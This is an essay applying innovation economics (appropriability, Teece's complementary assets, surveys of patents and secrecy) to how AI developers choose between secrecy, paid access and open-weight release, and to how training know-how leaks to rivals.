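# Why AI developers choose secrecy, open release or paid access, and what this does to safety

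## Profiting from knowledge, and the ways a model can be released

Economists use the term appropriability for how much of the return from an invention the innovator can keep. They developed the idea for chemicals, aircraft and medical machines, but it fits artificial intelligence closely. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek spend very large sums on models that consist of computer files, and anyone who holds the files can copy them. Some developers publish the files for anyone to download. Others offer paid access, keeping the files on computers they control and letting customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (a channel through which a customer's own software sends requests). Some reserve their strongest models for selected customers or their own staff.

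These choices affect safety as well as profit. Publishing a model may give a dangerous capability to people the developer would have turned away, but it also lets outside researchers examine the model without the developer's permission. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes developers' motives as a mixture of public positioning and competitive strategy. The competitive motive has a long literature.

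### Why knowledge is hard to sell

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the classic statement of the problem, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) treated invention as the production of information and thought a competitive market would produce too little of it. Information may cost a great deal to produce but costs very little to pass on. From society's point of view, a new method should therefore be free to everyone who can use it, but then nobody has a reason to pay for the research. An inventor who does manage to charge will shut out some people who would have benefited.

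Charging for information is difficult anyway. Without legal protection, an inventor cannot simply sell it on the open market, because any one buyer can reproduce it and end the seller's monopoly. The inventor can use it privately instead, though another firm may be better placed to exploit it. Buyers face a different problem, which Arrow called a fundamental paradox. They do not know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying. Someone with a better recipe for steel must either describe it to the mill, and so give it away, or ask the mill to pay for something it has not seen. Arrow thought buyers might rely on what similar information had been worth in the past, but that is a poor guide to the value of any particular item.

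Property rights would resolve the paradox, since the seller could show the recipe and still forbid its use. Arrow doubted that the law could ever protect information completely. Using information productively reveals part of it, employees carry it to other firms, and courts struggle to distinguish one item of information from a similar one. He imagined a metal that turns out to resist high heat. A perfect patent would have to let its owner charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance, as well as any rival who heard of the discovery and began testing chemically related metals.

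Inventors still earn money, partly because imitation takes time. *The Logic of Appropriability* (Winter, 2006) draws this point from the work of the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Suppose an innovator sells one unit a day at price *P*, each unit costs *c* to make, and rivals need Δ*t* days to catch up, a period called lead time. The innovator earns (*P* − *c*)Δ*t* before competition drives the price down, and that sum may cover the cost of innovating. Secrecy can lengthen the lead time.

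Winter also argues that an inventor will go ahead if at least one available commercial strategy makes *S* × *V* larger than *C*, where *C* is the cost of the invention, *V* is the total benefit to society under that strategy, and *S* is the share of *V* that the inventor keeps. Suppose an invention costs 10. If the inventor publishes it, the total benefit might be 100 and the inventor's share 5 per cent, which brings in 5, less than the cost. If the inventor keeps it secret and sells only the products, the benefit might shrink to 40 while the share rises to half, which brings in 20. The invention gets made, but society receives 40 where it might have had 100. Winter suggests that this incentive to choose strategies with a high share and a smaller total may slow progress. He also notes that a tiny share is enough when *V* is enormous or *C* is small, so low appropriability does not by itself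 rule out invention.

### Teece's framework

Arrow's analysis does not explain why some pioneers with excellent products earn little from them while later entrants do well. *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) offered what became the standard account. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the paper, bases this account on three elements: the appropriability regime, the dominant design and complementary assets.

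An appropriability regime is the set of legal and technical conditions that make an invention easy or hard to copy. Teece thinks patents give little protection outside chemicals and simple mechanical inventions, because rivals can often invent around them at modest cost and infringement is hard to prove. Trade secrecy helps only if a firm can sell its product without exposing how it works. Surveys of firms find that the best method of protection varies a good deal between industries. The technical side depends on whether the knowledge is codified (written down in a form others can use) or tacit (passed on only by showing people how). The formula for Coca-Cola syrup has a tight regime, while the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best use of limited resources, has a weak one because anyone who reads it can apply it.

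A dominant design is the form of a product that an industry settles on. At first, firms compete with quite different designs. Then one wins, as the Model T did among cars and the Douglas DC-3 among airliners, and firms compete on price, scale and efficient production. This transition is dangerous for a pioneer whose idea is easy to copy, because a follower may improve on the design and see its own version become the standard. De Havilland's Comet jet entered airline service years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and the 707 became the dominant design.

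Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to earn money from an invention, such as factories, distribution, servicing and a brand. Teece sorts them by how closely they depend on the invention.

- **Generic** assets serve many purposes. Ordinary equipment can make a new running shoe, apart from the moulds for the soles.
- **Specialised** assets involve dependence in one direction, either of the asset on the invention or of the invention on the asset.
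- **Cospecialised** assets involve dependence both ways. Mazda's rotary engine needed special repair shops, and those shops had no use without the engine.

An innovator can rent generic assets from many suppliers. Specialised and cospecialised assets take time and irreversible investment to build, which gives their owners bargaining power. In *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation*, Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2008) condense the resulting predictions into four cases and count cospecialised assets as specialised.

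| Regime | Assets needed | Who profits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Generic | Mostly consumers, through low prices | Simple toys |
| Weak | Specialised | Mostly the owners of the assets | EMI's CAT scanner |
| Tight | Generic | Mostly the innovator | Chip designers that hire outside factories |
| Tight | Specialised | Innovator and asset owners share | Biotechnology firms allied with drug companies |

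By the same reasoning, Teece recommends licensing by contract under a tight regime with generic assets, because the innovator avoids the capital cost and can replace a partner who disappoints. Universal Oil Products, a research firm that developed refining processes for the petroleum industry, could operate this way. If the assets are specialised, one or both sides of a contract risk losing an investment that has no value outside the relationship. The innovator may then do better to build or buy the assets, and a tight regime gives it time to do so.

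Under a weak regime, the innovator does not have that time. A partner who owns the factory or the sales force can learn the technology and become a better-placed competitor, so Teece urges the innovator to own the critical assets, or at least take a minority stake in them if cash is short. But he cautions that building a specialised asset is pointless if imitators can build it faster and more cheaply, and that under weak protection an innovator can follow the best available strategy and still lose.

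### The scanner and the personal computer

EMI was a British company whose businesses ranged from phonograph records to advanced electronics. In the late 1960s one of its senior research engineers, Godfrey Hounsfield, displayed a scan of a pig's brain. His work led to the CAT scanner, which combines X-rays and computing to produce cross-sectional pictures of the body. EMI brought the machine to the United States in 1973 and led the market at first, but had left the business by the eighth year.

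The regime was weak because, as Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel explain, the scanner recombined known technologies in a new way, so a competent engineering firm could take one apart and work out how to build another. General Electric was among EMI's first customers. The complementary assets were specialised. Hospitals needed training and servicing for a machine far more sophisticated than their usual equipment, and EMI could supply neither well. EMI also misjudged demand. Its managers were used to the British system, in which a few regional hospitals bought expensive machines, but American hospitals competed with one another by buying the latest ones, and EMI's American factory could not keep up.

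General Electric and another American firm, Technicare, already had the sales forces, service networks and reputation. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon passed them both. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries. General Electric later bought what remained of the scanner business. Courts eventually upheld some of EMI's patent claims, and royalties continued, but most of the profit had gone to other companies.

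EMI's best strategy is less clear than the story suggests. Teece thinks it could have formed a partnership with a company like Siemens. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel think it would probably have done best to license the scanner to General Electric itself. They argue that a firm should take royalties while it can if it has weak protection, lacks the necessary assets and faces strong rivals. Both judgements were made in hindsight. The case is also an imperfect test of the theory, because in 1977 the Carter administration began requiring government approval for large hospital purchases, and the market shrank sharply just as the competition arrived.

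IBM's personal computer, launched in 1981, is Teece's example of the opposite outcome, and its commercial logic resembles that of publishing a model. The machine had an ordinary architecture and mostly standard parts. IBM published technical information about the operating system, so outside firms could write software and build accessories without a contract. By mid-1983, IBM estimated that at least 3,000 such products existed. Because of IBM's reputation, those firms believed the machine would become a standard worth investing in. Makers of compatible computers then entered the market too and cut into IBM's growth. Teece infers, without giving figures, that IBM's return was still attractive.

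### What a model consists of, and what it costs to copy

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A language model may have hundreds of billions of them, and whoever has them can run and modify the model. Nobel and colleagues describe how the other parts fit together. Training code runs on specialised chips and processes training data to produce the weights. These are combined with an architecture, which is the structure of the model, and usually with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain text. Separate code then runs the finished model, often with filters.

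The parts differ greatly in what they cost to copy. Weights are the extreme case, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, but anyone who has the weights can duplicate them by copying a file. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel put the usual cost of imitating an innovation at 40 to 60 per cent of the original cost, so an imitator saves a far larger share of that cost by copying leaked or published weights than General Electric did by imitating EMI. Code is equally cheap to duplicate, but it does not yield a working model without data and computing power. Data files are also easy to copy, but obtaining the data lawfully may be expensive. Nobel and colleagues cite press reports that large AI companies pay $25 million to $50 million or more for licences to private datasets.

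Training know-how can't be copied like a file. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj liken much of it to a craft, learned through trial and error in choosing architectures, preparing data and adjusting settings. They compare it with early genetic engineering, which spread slowly for years, even though the underlying science was open, because newcomers needed long apprenticeships with the pioneers. A rival must hire people with the know-how or repeat the trials. Computing power is a physical asset that must be bought or rented. Meta's plan to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024 implied about $10 billion at retail prices, and publishing a model's weights would not give any of those chips away. Azoulay and colleagues count computing power among six complementary assets that they expect to favour large incumbents.

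Researchers disagree about whether the appropriability regime for AI is weak or tight. In *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, Teece (2018) called it weak for many digital businesses and especially weak for enabling technologies, which support many other products and which he said include AI. Azoulay and colleagues tentatively judge it tight, because of secrecy and tacit knowledge much more than patents. They expect this protection to erode as engineers change employers, and they doubt it will keep capable entrants out for long. Both assessments are based on the nature of the technology and on older industries, and neither measures how fast AI knowledge leaks.

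Much of the disagreement disappears when the parts of a model are considered separately. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, in 2017, and Azoulay and colleagues treat it as a plausible dominant design. Anyone can use it, like the simplex algorithm. The weights of a particular model are more like the Coca-Cola formula, a trade secret, as long as the developer keeps them on its own machines. An AI developer therefore has unusual control over how easily others can copy its invention, since it can quickly make the most valuable part free to copy by releasing the weights.

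### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have several options between secrecy and complete publication. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access. The fourth includes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples to suit a particular purpose.

| Level of access | What users can do | What the developer hands over | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
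| Fully closed (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing directly | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through a particular app or interface | Outputs | Yes, for future use |
| Programming interface (Anthropic's Claude 4) | Send requests from their own software | Outputs, potentially in bulk | Yes, for future use |
| Fine-tuning through an interface (OpenAI's GPT-5) | Adapt the model to their needs as well | Outputs and some control over behaviour | Yes, for future use |
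| Open-weight (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download, run and modify the model | Weights | No |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence (BigScience's BLOOM) | Study and reuse the training materials too, within the licence | Weights, data and code | No |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | Weights, data and code | No |

The important boundary is between the fourth level and the fifth, where the weights leave the developer's computers. Most models published beyond it are more accurately called "open-weight" than "open source", the term people often use for all of them, because the developer releases the weights without the training data or the training code. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for running them and a licence that restricts their use. The developer of a fully open model releases the weights, data and code with no such restrictions,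 so that others can study how the model was made and, if they have the computing power, try to train it again.

Paid access offers a way around Arrow's paradox. A customer can judge the model's value by trying it on her own work, and she gets some answers but not the weights. Arrow's other point, that using information partly reveals it, still holds. A rival can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The developer can close an account, withdraw the model, or repair a fault for every user at once, but it cannot take back answers already given.

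A developer that publishes a model's weights loses that control. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can deter many casual users by deleting a model, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. If the developer releases a corrected version, it cannot make anyone adopt it. A licence gives the developer a legal claim against people who break its terms, if it can find them, but does not remove the file from their machines.

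A single scale from closed to open leaves things out. Nobel and colleagues argue that each component has its own degree of openness, so a developer may publish the weights but keep its data secret, or keep the weights secret but disclose its system prompt. Openness in one part may also be worth little without another, since people who can download a very large model may not be able to afford the chips to run it. The scale also doesn't show how many people receive access. A developer can offer a programming interface to the public or only to a handful of chosen customers, and the second is one form of restricted release.

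Some developers use that freedom to release a model in stages, giving it to larger and larger groups and checking for faults before each expansion. A company that starts with paid access can still publish the weights later, but once it has published them, it can restrict access only to future models.

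## What surveys of innovators say about patents, secrecy and lead time

Teece argued that an innovator's best strategy depends on how easily rivals can copy the invention. To find out whether patents, secrecy or a head start slow those rivals down, economists have mostly asked the people who run industrial research. Much of the evidence comes from two American surveys, one run by researchers at Yale in the early 1980s and the other by researchers at Carnegie Mellon in 1994. Both surveys cover manufacturing, not AI, but they separate new products from new production processes, which is a useful distinction for thinking about a trained model.

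### Two surveys of research managers

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reported the results of the Yale survey. The researchers surveyed senior research managers at publicly traded firms and received 650 replies covering 130 lines of business. Managers described what was typical of their industry, so they didn't have to disclose their own employer's practice. They rated six ways of protecting a new product or process from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). One was "moving quickly down the learning curve", which means gaining production experience, and the lower costs that come with it, before anyone else.

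For the Carnegie Mellon survey, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh collected answers from 1,478 manufacturing research laboratories and published them in 2000 as *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*. They asked each laboratory for what percentage of its recent innovations a given method had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage. They added a question on manufacturing capability, one of Teece's complementary assets.

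| Method | Processes, Yale (1–7) | Products, Yale (1–7) | Processes, Carnegie Mellon (% of innovations) | Products, Carnegie Mellon (% of innovations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 | 23 (patents in general) | 35 (patents in general) |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.3 | 3.8 | No separate question | No separate question |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 | 51 | 51 |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 | 38 | 53 |
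| Learning curve | 5.0 | 5.1 | No question | No question |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 | 31 | 43 |
| Manufacturing capability | No question | No question | 43 | 46 |

Patents were rated poorly in both surveys. The Yale managers rated them the weakest protection for processes, and above only secrecy for products. The Carnegie Mellon laboratories rated patents below every other method in the table for both products and processes. Lead time was rated highly in both surveys, although the Carnegie Mellon laboratories rated it below secrecy and manufacturing capability for processes.

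The surveys differ on how well secrecy protects products. Secrecy ranked near the bottom in the Yale survey and almost level with lead time at the top in the Carnegie Mellon survey. The two surveys used different questions and samples, which may explain part of the change. Cohen and colleagues point out that a firm can use several kinds of protection in sequence, keeping a product secret until launch and then relying on its head start or a patent. Answers about "effectiveness" could refer to either stage.

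Levin and colleagues also found that managers who rated secrecy highly for protecting processes tended to rate lead time and the learning curve highly too. This fits Winter's point that secrecy can lengthen a lead. For products, managers who rated lead time and the learning curve highly tended to give high ratings to good sales and service, and the link with secrecy was much weaker.

### Why drugs and chemicals differ

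Patents work well in a few industries, though the averages don't show this. In the Yale survey, drug companies rated product patents 6.5 out of 7, makers of organic chemicals rated them 6.1, and computer makers rated them 3.4. Among the eighteen industries with ten or more replies, drugs was the only one in which most managers thought product patents more effective than any other method.

Levin and colleagues think patents work better in some industries because courts can compare inventions more easily there. A patented molecule has an exact structure, so the owner can show that a rival's molecule is identical. Showing that a component of one complicated machine does the same work in substantially the same way as a component of another is much harder. The ranking supports this explanation, since simple mechanical products, such as compressors and power-driven hand tools, came just after chemicals.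 In other industries, the usual problem was that competitors could legally "invent around" a patent. Managers in 60 per cent of industries rated that limitation above 5 out of 7.

Even for drugs, laboratories in the Carnegie Mellon survey said patents protected only about half of their product innovations, roughly the same share as secrecy. A drug firm can keep its research secret for years and still patent the molecule.

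Firms in other industries still take out many patents. Executives told Levin and colleagues that patents helped them measure the performance of research staff and enter countries that required foreign firms to license technology locally. Cohen and colleagues found other motives, including blocking rivals from patenting related inventions, gaining a bargaining position and avoiding lawsuits. A large patent portfolio is therefore weak evidence that patents keep competitors from copying.

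### How quickly and cheaply rivals copy

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner estimated how much time and money imitators need, which ratings on a scale don't show. They studied 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, the imitator spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long. Despite the patents, rivals copied about 60 per cent of the successful patented innovations within four years.

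Patents raised the cost of copying by an amount that varied with the industry. Levin and colleagues report that Mansfield and his co-authors put the increase at 30 percentage points of the original cost in drugs, 20 in chemicals and 7 in electronics. Respondents to the Yale survey gave estimates in a similar order, with 40 points for drugs, 25 to 30 for chemicals and 7 to 15 for major products in three branches of electronics.

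The Yale managers also estimated the cost and time needed to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. For a major new product, the most common cost estimate was 51 to 75 per cent of the innovator's research cost without a patent and 76 to 100 per cent with one. In 89 of 129 industries, the typical manager expected duplication of a major unpatented product to take between one and three years. For more ordinary unpatented products, the typical estimate was a year or less in 85 industries.

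Rivals usually know about a new product well before they can sell one like it. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield asked 100 American firms when competitors learned of their plans and their technology. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. In all but one of the ten industries that Levin and colleagues cite from this work, the typical firm said that rivals understood what a new product was and how it worked six to twelve months after its development. The rest of the lead came from the time rivals needed to build a competing version and bring it to market.

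Copying can be expensive even where legal protection is weak. Levin and colleagues found several industries, including guided missiles, where managers thought little of patents but said that duplicating a product was very expensive whether or not it was patented. The products were so complicated that taking one apart was a large project. Also, in the typical industry, only three to five companies could duplicate a major innovation.

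### How much of the benefit innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus used national statistics to estimate how the gains from technological progress between 1948 and 2001 were divided between producers, as extra profit, and consumers, through lower prices. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit.

Nordhaus acknowledged that the figure may look implausibly low, but he thought it fitted another puzzle about American business, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Non-financial corporations had earned an average of 5.9 per cent a year after tax over four decades, very close to their cost of capital, although large and lasting profits from innovation should have pushed that average up.

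The estimate covers the whole economy, including improvements that no identifiable firm invented or could have charged for, so it probably understates the share of the benefit that a successful company keeps from one deliberate invention. It cannot be used to predict the return on a particular AI model. Under Winter's condition, an inventor who keeps the estimated 2.2 per cent of the benefit breaks even only if the benefit is about 45 times the cost.

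A small share need not be bad for progress either. Levin and colleagues cite the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, where firms built quickly on one another's advances. They suggest that strong protection for each advance might have made that pace impossible.

### Software firms in the official surveys

The older surveys left out software and most small firms. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) fills part of this gap with the US Census Bureau's Business R&D and Innovation Survey for 2008 to 2015, which sampled more than 40,000 businesses a year. The Bureau asked firms whether each type of intellectual property protection had been very, somewhat or not important to them that year.

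Most American businesses don't invent much, and most said that no form of protection mattered to them. After weighting the answers to represent all firms with five or more employees, Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that only 5 per cent considered ordinary invention patents at least somewhat important, compared with 14 per cent for trade secrets. In the raw sample, which contains far more firms that do research, the figures were 35 and 52 per cent. Only 1.4 per cent of businesses obtained patents, but those businesses carried out 87 per cent of private research and development.

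In information technology, 15 per cent of firms rated patents at least somewhat important and 38 per cent rated trade secrets that way, again weighted to represent all firms. In the life sciences, the figures were 53 and 63 per cent. However, the information technology group is broad and includes computer hardware, telecommunications, and engineering and management consultancies as well as software.

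The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* gives more specific figures for 2022. This official table covers companies that spent at least $50,000 on research and development. It has no separate category for AI developers, which might be spread across software publishing, data processing and hosting, and research services.

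| Percentage calling it "very important", 2022 | Patents | Trade secrets | Copyright | Trademarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in the survey | 28.1 | 45.5 | 26.1 | 36.0 |
| Software publishers | 16.2 | 45.0 | 43.8 | 51.5 |
| Data processing and hosting | 25.0 | 47.8 | 30.7 | 40.6 |
| Scientific research and development services | 46.6 | 55.6 | 18.9 | 27.8 |
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 59.2 | 64.7 | 21.6 | 41.2 |

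Software publishers cared less about patents than companies in general, and 61.5 per cent of them said patents were not important at all. They rated trade secrets and copyright almost equally important. Copyright bars rivals from copying a program's text but not from writing their own program that does the same job, so it complements secrecy about methods. Software publishers rated trademarks highest, which suggests that many of them depend on brand recognition. Teece would count this as a complementary asset.

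More companies valued trade secrets than patents in earlier years too. IP CloseUp's *Trade Secrets are More Important than Trademarks, Copyrights and Patents* (2022) reports that in 2018 about 76 per cent of companies active in research called trade secrets at least somewhat important, while 49 per cent said the same of patents. By 2022 the figures were roughly 70 and 45 per cent. In Europe, a 2017 European Union Intellectual Property Office study of data from almost 200,000 firms, summarised by The IT Law Wiki, also found that most types of firm used trade secrets more than patents, and that innovating firms often used both.

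These official American figures can't show whether secrecy matters more than lead time. The government asks about legal forms of protection and, as Mezzanotti and Simcoe acknowledge, leaves out lead time and complementary assets. The best comparisons that include them still come from surveys of manufacturers in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Whose answers these are

All the rankings depend on managers' judgement. Levin and colleagues acknowledged that one manager's 5 may be another's 6, and that managers within a single industry often disagreed. Their main rankings held up when they weighted the replies differently or dropped industries with only one or two respondents. Mezzanotti and Simcoe also compared answers with behaviour and found that firms that called patents important did obtain more of them. Nobody can run the same check on secrecy, because there is no register of trade secrets.

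The Yale sample also left out firms without publicly traded shares, which excludes most start-ups. Levin and colleagues suspected that patents may matter more to a small new company, which cannot easily build a sales force and may have nothing to sell but its patents. The results may therefore apply less well to young AI companies, although the largest of them have raised enough money to build complementary assets that an ordinary start-up could not afford.

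Selection is a deeper problem, because firms don't choose at random how to protect each invention. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) describes an argument by the economists Anton and Yao. Rivals can learn from a patent how an invention works, but imitating it is worth the risk of a lawsuit only if the invention is a big advance. Firms should therefore patent their minor inventions and keep the most important ones secret.

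If Anton and Yao are right, comparing patented inventions with secret ones partly means comparing small inventions with large ones, so higher profits from the secret inventions would not prove that secrecy produced them. Firms' own ratings have a related weakness, because a company that has organised its staff and premises around secrecy will find secrecy effective. The surveys describe what firms rely on, but cannot show what would happen if a firm switched to another form of protection.

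### Products, processes and a trained model

In the Yale survey, managers preferred secrecy to patents for processes and patents to secrecy for products. Levin and colleagues explain this difference by who gets to see the invention. A steelmaker can keep a better process inside its own plant and sell only the steel. But a firm with a new product has to sell it to customers and wants to advertise what is new about it, and a competitor can buy one and take it apart. Managers accordingly rated reverse engineering 4.8 out of 7 as a way of learning about rivals' products and 4.1 for learning about their processes.

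Patents also suit processes less well than products. Managers in the Yale survey complained more often that a process could not be patented, or that the patent document disclosed too much. Process patents are hard to enforce too, because a competitor who copies a process will use it on its own premises, where the patent owner can't see it.

Training an AI model resembles a production process because it happens on the developer's computers, and customers never need to see the data, the failed experiments or the settings that worked. Under paid access, the product is the model's answers, and the weights stay with the developer, like the machinery in a factory. The survey evidence suggests that such a developer would advertise what its model can do but say little about how it trained the model, and that it would depend on lead time and service to keep its customers, with patents playing a minor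 part.

Publishing the weights makes the model a product that competitors can examine and modify, much as General Electric could examine EMI's scanner. The training process can still remain secret, because the weights do not come with a record of the data or methods that produced them. A developer that expects to train better models later has a reason to keep that process secret, which would help explain why open-weight releases usually leave out the training data and code.

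The comparison with a factory has two weaknesses. Rivals can train their own models on a model's answers, whereas a steel bar is of little use for building another steel mill, so selling the answers gives away more than selling most manufactured goods does. Secrecy about a process may also delay rivals less than its high rating suggests. Managers in the Yale survey estimated that, in most categories, duplicating a process would take only slightly more time and money than duplicating a product.

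Employees who leave can also take knowledge of a process with them. In a group of 43 of the 130 industries, the Yale managers rated hiring a competitor's research staff as the most effective way to learn about its new processes, ahead of reverse engineering and independent research.

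## What AI developers keep secret, and how it gets out

An AI developer has several things to hide about how it trains a model. Rivals can work out some of them from published research or from the product itself. They can learn the rest only from insiders or by repeating the work.

### What outsiders can reconstruct

| What the developer can hide | What outsiders can usually learn | How a rival could replace it |
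|---|---|---|
| Weights | Almost nothing about the numbers, unless someone copies the file | Train another model of similar ability |
| Training data | The broad kinds of source | Collect similar material and guess how to select and clean it |
| Architecture | The general design, but often not the size | Start from published designs and open-weight models |
| Training methods | The results, and sometimes a paper | Experiment until something works as well |
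| Failed experiments | Almost nothing | Make the same mistakes |
| Craft knowledge | Very little in writing | Hire people who have it |

A rival that doesn't have a model's weights can't recompute them, because training starts from random numbers and two runs of the same recipe normally produce different weights. But the rival only needs a model that does the job as well, and it can get part of the way there by training its own model on the first model's answers.

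Architecture is the least secret ingredient, although developers have become more guarded about model size. Azoulay and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers), but for its successor, GPT-4, they had only an outside estimate of more than a trillion.

The secret part of a developer's training data is largely the selection. Much of the raw text comes from the public web, so a rival can gather something similar, but the rival does not know what the developer discarded or in what proportions it mixed the rest. Newer models also go through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and receives a score for each attempt. Customers who use the finished model never see these environments. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*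 (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's research.

Failed experiments are even harder for outsiders to detect, because nothing in the finished product reveals them. A list of ideas that did not work would be very valuable to a competitor, which could skip them.

Developers treat some information about their research as valuable even when it doesn't explain how to build a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

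### Why patents do little

An inventor who cannot keep an invention secret can sometimes patent it, but Azoulay and colleagues doubt that patents do much to protect large AI models from imitation. Their first example is the transformer, which Google's researchers outlined on a preprint site in 2017. Publishing an invention generally prevents anyone from patenting it later, though companies could still patent particular versions of the mechanism.

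But early publication can't be the whole explanation. Google did obtain a US patent on a neural network of this type in 2019, and competitors built their models on the transformer anyway.

A more general obstacle is that American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and much AI research may count as abstract, as a lot of software does. A better rule for adjusting weights during training, for example, is a piece of mathematics. To patent it, an applicant has to tie it to a specific technical improvement, which makes the patent narrower and easier to invent around. Even a valid patent on a training method would be hard to enforce because infringers use the method in private, the same reason managers gave about factory processes.

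Patent examination is also slow. An American application typically takes about two years, whereas Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 two months later. A developer may have abandoned the method by the time the patent office decides.

AI companies still apply for patents. Azoulay and colleagues list a Google patent on compressing neural networks to reduce the computation they need, a Microsoft patent on sorting items into categories, and an Nvidia patent on testing autonomous machines in virtual environments. Adobe has patented the Photoshop feature that fills in the background when a user deletes part of a picture. These patents cover product features or techniques peripheral to large models, and none would stop a competitor from training a language model. Azoulay and colleagues compare such patents to lottery tickets, which may be worth buying even if most prove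 worthless. OpenAI also has patents but has pledged to use them only defensively, which fits the survey finding that firms often want patents for bargaining and for protection against lawsuits.

### Why companies published, and why they stopped

For years the leading companies published research that they could have kept secret. The transformer paper is the best-known case. In 2020, a group at OpenAI published "scaling laws" that relate a language model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. DeepMind followed in 2022 with a method for dividing a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data. Competitors could use each of these papers to spend their money better.

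Publishing lets rivals read a company's research, but forbidding it makes recruiting harder, because researchers build their reputations on papers. Azoulay and colleagues mention competition for scarce AI talent and the chance to influence standards as reasons for a large company to choose openness.

Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer measured this trade-off in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021). They took about 800,000 scientific publications that American companies produced between 1980 and 2015, and used patent citations to see whose inventions drew on them. Companies produced more research when their own inventions used it, and less when their rivals' inventions did.

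The same calculation changed for language models once they became a product. While the models earned little, a company lost little if a competitor used its published research. By January 2023, according to figures that Azoulay and colleagues cite, OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users, and a published improvement could help a direct competitor win them. The 2021 study fits this case imperfectly, because Arora and his co-authors used publications to measure how much research companies did, whereas AI developers kept spending heavily on research but became more selective about what they published.

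OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, marked a shift towards secrecy by withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace* lists the same details as secret. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Both were reasons to withhold the details, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. OpenAI also said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

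Google DeepMind moved the same way. Based on interviews with current and former researchers, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a stricter approval process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo is a compromise that gives the company six months of lead time but still lets researchers publish eventually.

Developers sometimes give only a commercial reason for secrecy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the company's models from that year had needed less computing power to train than outsiders assumed. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. McCandlish accepted that publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage, but thought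 they had become too important to regulation to withhold.

### People who change jobs

Restricting papers doesn't stop employees from taking what they know to other companies. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023, several of them to found AI companies. McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, worked on OpenAI's scaling laws before they helped found Anthropic.

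Employers elsewhere often use non-compete agreements to slow such moves, but California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, generally refuses to enforce them. Companies there have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A departing engineer may use general skill and experience but may not take the company's files or reveal its specific secrets. A competitor that discovers the same method independently does not violate trade-secret law.

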